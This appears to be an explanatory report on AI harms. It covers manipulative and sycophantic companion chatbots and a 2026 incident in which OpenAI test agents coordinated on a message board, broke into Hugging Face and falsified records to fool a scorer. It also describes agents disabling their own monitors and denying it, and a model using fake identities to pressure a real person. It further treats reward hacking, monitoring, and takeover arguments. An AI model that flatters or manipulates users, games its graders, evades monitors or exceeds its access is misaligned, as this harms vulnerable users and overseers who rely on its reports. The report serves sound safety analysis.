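Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the other replies. Enjoyment was not why people stayed. In a sample of those who kept writing, 75% said again that they wanted to go.

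Unlike the experiments on phones and social media, this one varied the product's design, and it is the clearest evidence that a seller can get people to act against what they had decided to do. But the harm was tiny, since even the most effective reply delayed people by less than a minute and a half. Nobody has measured what happens when the same companion uses such replies every night. Users might learn to ignore them, or the lonely man might lose an hour of sleep.

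In a further experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A company that tracked both time spent and complaints would therefore have good reason to drop the arm-grabbing messages, but less reason to drop the "one more thing" messages, which kept people longest.

### Loneliness, heavy use and benefit

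Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who talked for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels.

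Randomization doesn't support that finding, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose marriage broke down in the second week might feel lonelier and turn to the chatbot more. Heavy use might also make people lonelier, and the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

The randomized comparisons gave small and mixed results. People assigned personal topics ended 0.03 points lonelier on a four-point scale than people who chose their own, but they were less dependent on the chatbot. Both voices looked slightly better than text when the analysis held talking time constant. But people used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, so if longer use does harm, holding time constant hides some of that voice's harm. Average loneliness fell a little over the month, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues couldn't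 rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season.

Some chatbots seem to help people. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial of a therapy chatbot for American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Its users' symptoms improved significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. De Freitas had earlier found that companion chatbots can relieve loneliness.

### How common the problem is

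Many people now use AI in ways that could expose them to such tactics. Kirk and colleagues surveyed British adults before their trial and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 8% did so every week. Most of these users relied on general-purpose chatbots rather than companion apps, so the design of ChatGPT or Claude probably affects more people than the design of Replika.

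Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 by what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could distort a user's beliefs, or if the user hands over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. The most common severe form was potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

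In a typical case, a user suspected that colleagues or the government were watching them, Claude emphatically agreed, and the user built on its answer. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and in 0.018% they had acted in ways that they seemed to recognize as not their own. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it.

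The one in 1,300 figure is a rate per conversation. If the risk were the same in every conversation, someone who had 1,000 of them in a year would have about a 53% chance of at least one with severe potential. But the risk is surely uneven, and it is probably concentrated among people in crisis, so that most users never have such a conversation and a few have many. Sharma and colleagues couldn't follow individuals across conversations, so the share of people affected remains unknown.

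The classifications are also rough. The model's rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but the scale had only four levels. A conversation with severe potential for harm may do none, for instance if the user tells a sister about it and she changes their mind.

Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had chosen to rate. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics explains only part of this, because the rates also rose within those topics. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, as Claude got better at ordinary tasks, fewer people would have had technical failures to complain about, so emotional conversations would have made up more of the sample.

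In the same sample, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, and to those in which they had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average only when users showed signs, often by expressing regret, of having acted or judged against their own values. This is an example of the proxy gap in real data, because users can't mark down a harm they haven't noticed. A company that trained Claude on these ratings would therefore reward it for confirming a delusion as long as the user stayed convinced.

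Distress among users is a different measure and is easy to misread. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

We can't tell from these figures whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. People in crisis look for someone to talk to, and a service with that many users would hear from many of them even if it had no effect on them. OpenAI could have published the same percentage whether ChatGPT had caused 1% of the suicidal crises in the count, which would be 12,000 people in a week, or had calmed that many people and prevented an attempt by each. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who had no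 access, or randomly vary how the chatbot responds. The percentages do show how many people a bad answer could hurt, whatever brought them to the chatbot.

Reporting doesn't always keep this distinction. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026) says in its headline that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious psychological harms. The paper behind the article, by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London, draws on existing studies to link extensive use to addiction-like attachment and self-harm. It also mentions short-term reductions in loneliness.

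### The worst cases and the lawsuits

The most detailed evidence of severe harm comes from Moore and colleagues, a Stanford-led team that analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 users. The team selected users who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had reported it, finding some through a support group and others through journalists. It also excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the study can't show how often chatbots harm people in this way.

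In the conversations, users came to believe that they had discovered faster-than-light travel, or that the chatbot was conscious and its developer was killing others like it. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

Moore and colleagues used another AI model to label the messages and found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. That figure is inflated because it includes any reply that sums up what the user has said, which a good therapist also does. In 37.5% of their messages, chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, which is stronger evidence of sycophancy.

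Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. These 19 people were chosen for how badly things had gone, so the 10% rate cannot be applied to OpenAI's 1.2 million users. Users also expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged these thoughts, 33% and 17%.

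In the logs, conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or it may develop in conversations that would have been long anyway. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Where the model was known, most messages involved GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI didn't sell as a companion.

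Other collections of cases have the same limits. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathered 185 first-hand and second-hand reports of harm and judged that 102 of them involved delusions. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. These reports make it hard to dismiss the harm as imaginary, but some of the people described would probably have become ill without a chatbot, and nobody knows how many.

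Courts will have to answer a version of that question for individuals. Two of the best-known cases are the suicides of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who used Character.ai, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT. In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. The next month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against sycophantic and delusional outputs.

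The companies had already made changes. In August 2025 OpenAI described plans to direct users in crisis to help and to have people review conversations that suggested a risk of physical harm. Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended roleplay for users under 18.

A lawsuit only alleges harm, and a settlement doesn't have to establish what caused it. But a court can examine one person's full conversations alongside their medical history, which no study of averages can do. It can also order a company to hand over its internal tests, which could show whether anyone there knew that flattery or attachment was keeping vulnerable people talking.

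## Misaligned agents: the argument for catastrophe and the record so far

AI agents have never taken over, so the case for expecting a takeover rests partly on an argument about future systems and partly on smaller failures by present ones. The best-documented failure came in July 2026, when about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

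The argument is roughly that companies will build agents that plan and act better than people, and that training may leave some of these agents with goals nobody intended. Power, resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so the agents will seek all three. People may not notice, or notice too late to stop them, and humanity could then lose control permanently.

The argument requires all five steps to hold, so modest disagreements about each step compound. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a 17% chance that all five hold, compared with 0.2% for someone who gives each step 30%.

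### Agents that outmatch people

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) use the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a hypothetical system that does every kind of intellectual work much better than humans. They assume that it would pursue goals, and they argue that incentives favour building agents over tools that only advise people. Events have largely settled whether companies will build agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in the tests that led to the July attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

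Whether any agent will be able to dominate humanity is much less settled. Intelligence alone doesn't supply factories, electricity or soldiers, and an agent that can break into a server may still be unable to keep a power station running without people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect AGI to act through people or remote-controlled machines, such as drones, until it has robots of its own. They consider dominance plausible but don't claim to have proved it.

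### How training produces goals nobody intended

Reward hacking is the better-documented route. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an old example from a boat-racing game, where an agent learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. In a recent, more serious example, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software package, and the agent broke into the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward.

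Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the agent did before it got a high score, including any cheating. Suppose an agent attempts a hard task 10,000 times. It works honestly in 9,500 attempts and succeeds in 1% of them. It cheats in the other 500 and fools the scorer in 20% of them. The training then reinforces 95 honest attempts and 100 dishonest ones, although only one attempt in 20 was dishonest. If the task is impossible, the training reinforces only cheating.

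OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed for hidden files and evaluation code during one of the training runs behind the model that drove the July attack. It says training then reinforced this behaviour. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio offered a similar explanation in September, according to the Romanian news report *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. The same report describes an agent that got round a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The AI model grading the task marked some of the agent's answers correct and didn't consistently flag what the agent had done.

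Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the score is right. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent only on projects where it is allowed to use every file it can open. The agent could learn to use what it has permission to use, or to use whatever it can open. Both rules earn the same score in every training session, so training could produce either one. They lead to different behavior only when the agent comes across something like a stranger's password. A better scorer would fix reward hacking, but here the developer would need training sessions where the agent can open files it isn't allowed to use.

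OpenAI describes a possible real example. It trains some agents to work together, and it believes that agents generalized from this training when they found ways to communicate without permission. In another case, which resembles the invented one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet in June 2026 and paid for something with it, reasoning that it could use the details because they were public. Neither case proves what rule the model had learned, since different rules can produce the same act.

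Critics object that these are peculiar mistakes by fairly human-like systems, while the classic argument was about something more alien. That argument relied on orthogonality, the claim that we can't infer from a system's intelligence whether its goals are good. In the argument's strong form, an AI system's goals are a random draw from all possible goals, few of which leave room for people. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that this doesn't describe language models, because they learn mostly by imitating human text and so pick up roughly human goals.

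The criticism defeats the random draw but not the whole premise. The same essay warns that newer models go through a further stage of training that rewards correct answers rather than imitation, which could pull their goals away from human ones. Human-like goals also aren't always safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, which is a common human goal.

### Why almost any goal makes power useful

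Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom gave this step its best-known form, the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means because those means serve so many goals. An agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess would both benefit from more computing power, and neither will succeed if somebody switches it off.

A toy example shows why this might hold for most goals. An agent wants to reach one particular room out of ten and must choose between two doors. One opens onto a single room and the other onto a corridor with the other nine. For nine of the ten possible goals, the agent should take the corridor, which keeps more options open. Being switched off is like walking into the single room. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite a similar formal result, that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions.

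But the example counts every possible goal equally, so it has the same weakness as the random draw. If training mostly produces agents that prefer the single room because they aim to finish a job and stop, the number of other possible goals doesn't matter. AI Frontiers cites 2024 work by J. Dmitri Gallow, who found some truth in the thesis but thought that calling catastrophe the default outcome was a vast overstatement.

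Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss a different objection from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, who argues that an agent has reason to seek extreme power only if doing so serves its goals better than the alternatives, including seeking moderate power. An agent might do better by working directly on its task, and trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks. They reply that these drawbacks would be small for an agent sufficiently superior to humans, and that an agent with enough capacity could do its task and gather power at the same time.

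Whether an agent has reason to take over the world depends largely on its goal. "Have fun tonight" gives it little reason, while "maximize pleasure", with no limit in time or space, gives it a strong one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think developers have strong incentives to build agents with open-ended goals. The July attack suggests that limited goals can cause trouble too. Passing one test is a limited goal, but an agent facing an impossible test can never finish, and more access always seems like it might help. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access for the group.

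Another objection is that agents may not pursue any overall goal. Reinforcement learning might instead produce habits that different situations trigger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that training selects useful habits, and gathering resources is often useful. They also expect advanced agents to plan, because planning helps with many kinds of task. This expectation seems right for systems that companies sell to carry out long projects, but it doesn't show that those systems would plan to take over.

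### Would agents gain more by cooperating?

An evolutionary version of the objection is that natural selection has often favoured cooperation, because creatures that meet repeatedly can gain more from helping each other than from fighting. A capable agent might conclude that it would also gain more from cooperating with people, who run the power stations and can trade with it.

Suppose cooperation gives an agent a benefit of 3 every year. A successful takeover would give it 4 every year, and a failed one would leave it with nothing. If w is its chance of success, a takeover pays when

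4w > 3

so the agent should cooperate unless it has more than a 75% chance of winning. At 30%, a takeover would be foolish. At 90%, cooperation would be.

The argument is therefore reassuring about agents roughly as strong as we are, but much less so about far stronger ones. People trade with each other, but mostly not with chickens. According to an essay in AI Frontiers, the outcome is also likely to depend on what each side thinks the other will do. The essay proposes letting sufficiently capable AI systems own property, make contracts and bring some lawsuits, which would give them more to lose. If those rights raised the yearly benefit of cooperation from 3 to 3.8, an agent would need at least a 95% chance of winning for a takeover to be worthwhile.

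The essay also reports an argument by one of its authors, Peter Salib, that an AI system might avoid building a more powerful successor because it couldn't be sure the successor would share its goals. That would slow the growth in capability that the catastrophe argument depends on, unless people built the successor themselves.

### Noticing the problem and stopping it

Developers test models before releasing them, read their written reasoning and can shut them down, so they might stop a dangerous agent before it does much harm. The July attack offers evidence for and against this. OpenAI says its software for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the company hadn't switched it on for these tests. An internal team had also seen agents leaving each other messages in late May, but the managers handling a related outage in early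 July didn't understand what that meant.

It is encouraging that the remedy already existed, but one of the world's leading AI companies failed to apply it. That failure is harder to fix with research than the lack of a remedy would be.

Agents may also interfere with oversight. In October 2026 one OpenAI agent removed its own monitor during a coding job and then denied doing so, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. OpenAI couldn't say whether its agents had been overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring.

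Tests are a weaker check if models can recognize them. In December OpenAI acknowledged that more capable models notice signs of an artificial test and adjust their behaviour, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*. This doesn't necessarily make models look safer than they are, since OpenAI found that models more inclined to reason about how someone would grade them obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

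Finally, the argument requires the loss of control to last. In September, a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says in the same article that OpenAI lost control of a large part of its computing infrastructure in July. If so, the company regained control by stopping the tests and locking the model away. Permanent loss would require agents that could survive such a response.

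### What the March 2026 theorem proves

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a proof that misaligned agents can cause catastrophe. The proof does not assume that agents want power. The agent maximizes a proxy, r̃, instead of what its designer wants, r*. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning that it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. An objective that rewards an agent for copying what people do scores its actions instead.

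In one hypothetical example, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid. Its designer rewards it for fewer outages and for passing safety simulations. Many outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The score improves until the grid suffers a catastrophic blackout. A less capable agent would be safer because it couldn't get its changes accepted.

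The theorem compares two baselines. The first is the value of acting with no knowledge of the world or of anyone's preferences, as an untrained robot does when it falls over and leaves the world roughly as it was. The second is the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill. Marklund and colleagues expect this value to be close to zero because the agent would rearrange the world for reasons unrelated to human welfare. They set a safety threshold, V, between the two baselines and call an average result below V catastrophic.

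They then ask how much information about r* the proxy must contain to keep the agent above the threshold. The answer is

bits of information ≥ (1/a) × D

D = V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))

Here ε is the value of skilfully pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half a standard deviation. Attainability, a, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The outcome used is the one with the highest average chance.

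Attainability matters because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If any given outcome has a one in a million chance of being possible, the designer needs something like a million safe outcomes on the list before the agent can expect to find one that it can reach. With V set at 0.5 and other invented values, the formula gives:

| ε | Attainability | Minimum information |
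|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | about 2,300 bits |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1 million | about 4 million bits |
| 0.000001 | 1 in 1 billion | about 9 billion bits |

A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit of information. The last row would therefore require at least nine billion comparisons, more than one for every person alive. A small team could make enough comparisons for the first row in an afternoon. Written text can carry much more information than a comparison, and a reward model built on a language model has already learned from a great deal of text.

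Marklund and colleagues suggest that the real requirement for a coding agent could be millions or billions of terabytes, though this estimate isn't part of the proof. For D alone to reach a terabyte, ε would have to begin with trillions of zeros after the decimal point. It might be that small if nearly every conceivable record of the future were worthless noise. But an agent usually can't bring about arbitrary noise, whereas the theorem assumes that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether an agent can reach it.

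The proof also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences are more predictable than that, since anyone who knows that a designer objects to the death of one customer can guess how she feels about the next. A second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups, so that learning the value of one outcome reveals the values of the others in its group but nothing about those in other groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount of information needed could stay just as large, but they leave other kinds of generalization to future work.

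The paper models capability in two ways. In the main theorem, the agent knows its environment completely and picks the best possible plan for raising r̃. Another result, called Goldilocks' Law, adds a parameter for how hard the agent optimizes. This parameter works like the brake in training from human feedback and equals 1/β in the formula given earlier. The paper proves that even a proxy containing very little information can produce a better outcome than doing nothing, if the proxy is well chosen and the parameter is set low enough. This matches the example of Goodhart's law in which four draws helped and a hundred did harm. The proof doesn't show how low a developer should set the parameter.

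Two more conditions limit what the theorem implies about real systems. It assumes the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, but a real developer can correct an agent along the way. And companies usually stop training a model before they release it, so the model in use isn't explicitly maximizing anything. Marklund and colleagues say that no one has yet shown when such models are safe. The theorem also can't predict a number of deaths, because its threshold for "catastrophe" can lie anywhere up to the value of doing nothing.

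### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack began with a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task set up a message board, and other agents found it. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

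Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks. They had also read a paper about ExploitGym, and they expected OpenAI's scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained the flags.

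Some agents read the message board, judged the attack unethical and left. Another noted that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems and paused, but it resumed when a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorization.

A group plotting to escape human control would have reason to deceive people. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and instead tried to hide their cheating from the automated scorer. The investigators found agents falsifying the record of their own actions in over 7% of the transcripts, though only in small, obvious trials. An agent that learns to falsify records for a scorer could deceive a person the same way.

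The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained credentials and some internal data. Other agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. At OpenAI, agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster, but the company says its customers' data and services weren't affected. None of these accounts describes an injury or a death.

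People disagree about whether to blame the model or the test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* notes that OpenAI had turned off some of the model's usual safeguards and may have botched the testing environment, but argues that calling this anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point. OpenAI accepts both explanations. It says misalignment contributed, in the form of reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication and the adoption of other agents' goals. It also admits that it left out safeguards it uses for customers.

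OpenAI later ran a controlled comparison that helps to separate these causes. It measured how readily a model compromises infrastructure while taking ExploitGym, then added the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. With these added, this tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

The set-up therefore had a very large effect, but the change didn't remove the tendency. It's also impossible to tell from a ratio how common the behaviour remained, since a fall from 50% to just under 0.5% and a fall from 1% to just under 0.01% would both fit. Even a low rate could matter when a company runs tens of thousands of agents, because one agent started the message board that the others joined.

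The independent investigation also has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say that, apart from the removals they note, it took out nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They didn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

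### Other breaches in 2026

The attack prompted other developers to check their own tests. The table draws on the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) and Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

| Developer | Incident | Known damage | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models broke into three organizations | Intrusion into their systems | A faulty test set-up left the models connected to the internet |
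| Meta | A model broke into another company | Changes to its internal systems | A faulty test set-up gave the model internet access |
| Google | Gemini broke into three companies | Intrusion into their systems | A faulty test set-up left the model connected to the internet |
| OpenAI | An agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal | No access to personal information, according to the government | The models took actions that OpenAI did not intend |

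A faulty set-up explains how an agent reached a real company but not always why it attacked it. In Anthropic's tests, the models had a fictional scenario and instructions to break into another machine to find a flag. A model that thought a real company was part of the scenario made a mistake, in Shah and colleagues' sense of the word, because it didn't know it was doing harm. The attack by OpenAI's agents is harder to call a mistake, because some of them wrote that it was probably unauthorized.

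Anthropic disclosed a more troubling case on 23 October. During a UK AI Security Institute test earlier in the year, its model Mythos 5 had to retrieve data from a simulated network. The model created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software. Anthropic told the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people, but had great difficulty turning it away from the attack. A misconfigured test can't explain that persistence. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to take such destructive actions.

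Tests have produced very different rates for these failures. Anthropic found its three breaches in a review of more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that in a separate study by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%. The figures count different things. Many of Anthropic's runs probably gave the model no chance to reach a real organization, while "unauthorized action" can cover much less than a break-in. Neither figure estimates the chance that an office worker's coding agent will attack someone on a given day.

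### Disclosures from September to December

In September, OpenAI began publishing individual cases under a new disclosure framework, starting with six (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By late October its page listed 19. In one, OpenAI asked a model to find public information, but the model entered an organization's internal system, made changes, downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and didn't tell the evaluators.

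The totals vary widely. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations that its agents may have affected them. METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents, by the state's count. These numbers probably overlap, so adding them would count some events twice.

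The rise in disclosures that autumn also doesn't show that agents were getting worse at the time. Most of OpenAI's 19 incidents happened in May or June and came to light months later, partly because the company was looking harder.

Some of the incidents were minor. In July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, which had instructions to invent and carry out tasks on random webpages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a police website. The site marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI suspects that training the model to resist malicious instructions may have led it to write the scripts.

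Public suspicion of AI has sometimes gone beyond the evidence. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November, the Homeland Security secretary repeated a contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators and the companies traced the outages to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

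### How developers rate the danger

OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot" and says that loss-of-control incidents are possible with today's models. It now requires software to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol during training and tests that involve tools. In September it delayed the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI sells access to its models, so these precautions cost it money, which makes its warning more credible.

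Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further that month. IBTimes UK quotes him as warning that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. His forecast concerns a stronger system, and the known damage in 2026 is tiny by comparison.

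Developers' ratings depend on tests they mostly design themselves. In November OpenAI announced that four outside organizations would examine its models and safeguards, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for models that covertly work against their developers. It can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, according to Inc. Russia, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

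## Where the two threat models meet

People could lose control of their societies through purchases and business decisions that each look reasonable at the time, even if no AI agent seizes control. Commercial AI might then cause a catastrophe as large as the one people usually associate with a takeover, even though a chatbot that keeps a lonely man up late seems to lead to a very different disaster than an agent that breaks into a server.

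### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees it. People deliberately steer these institutions when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The institutions also have to look after people to some extent because they depend on them. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

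Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people even more than elections do. The dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it. The nearest examples are rentier states, whose governments are funded by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes. They can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and have less reason to listen to anyone else.

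The argument then assumes that AI will weaken this dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other work. AI could compete with people at nearly all intellectual work, including the jobs they would otherwise move into. Labour has earned about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Wages pay for much of that spending, so workers whom companies no longer need would also matter less as customers. Managers might prefer to keep people in charge, but a company that did so could lose to a faster rival that didn't.

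Something similar could happen in culture and government. Ideas that badly damaged the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities, but AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep the harmful ones in circulation. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing would need its citizens less and have fewer officers who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

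Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. For example, companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and persuasion. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, nobody starves, but people come to rely on a government that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe outcome. In the mild one, people stay comfortable in a booming economy that they no longer direct. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. The researchers call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe, a term that covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. By that standard, a catastrophe could happen without any deaths, which makes it hard to compare with one defined by a million deaths.

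Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that institutions are fairly well aligned with people, and they define alignment as satisfying what people want. This premise is weaker than it looks, because an economy that sells the lonely man another hour of conversation could pass that test. The companion company depends on users like him for all its revenue, which gives it a reason to keep him subscribing but not to let him sleep. An institution's dependence on people protects their needs only if the institution loses something when those needs go unmet.

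### Which steps need exploited wants

Most of the argument would go through in a world where no company exploited anyone's wants.

| Step | Would it happen without exploited wants? | What exploited wants could add |
|---|---|---|
| Companies replace workers with AI | Yes, if AI is cheaper or better | Very little |
| Households lose income and economic influence | Yes, unless governments redistribute income | Wasted spending |
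| Governments need citizens less | Yes, if AI supplies revenue and security | Very little |
| People turn to AI for company, advice and news | Yes, where it is useful | Heavier use, and difficulty leaving |
| Harmful ideas spread more easily | Partly, since AI systems could pass them to each other | Ideas tuned to people's weaknesses |
| People fail to resist | Partly, since they have less to bargain with | Distraction, false beliefs and attachment |

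Even if a government banned every manipulative chatbot, its citizens could still lose their jobs, and with them their influence over the state. Exploiting people's wants matters mainly in the last three rows, where it affects whether they understand what is happening and care enough to stop it.

Suppose chatbots become extremely hard to resist but people keep their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI-made content that would be far more potent than today's social media and would use people's weaknesses to direct their effort towards the goals of AI systems. This could do enormous damage. But employers would lose money on exhausted workers, and governments would lose tax revenue and recruits, so powerful organizations would have a motive to intervene. Exploitation therefore looks more dangerous if AI also replaces workers.

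### Slow harms that combine

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a single source, typically a superintelligent system, causes an abrupt event whose effects spread everywhere quickly and destroy humanity or permanently cripple it. On the accumulative route, smaller AI-related disruptions arise from many sources, spread through particular parts of society and make each other worse. They weaken society over time until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

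Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has ruined public debate, insecure household devices have given criminals access, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has removed nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on a response. Riots and then wars follow.

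In Kasirzadeh's scenario, AI assistants manipulate people, but mostly for propaganda rather than sales. The scenario ends with civilization breaking down, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear a civilization that might keep running smoothly without much regard for the people in it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how fast Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, because survivors might rebuild even after a global collapse.

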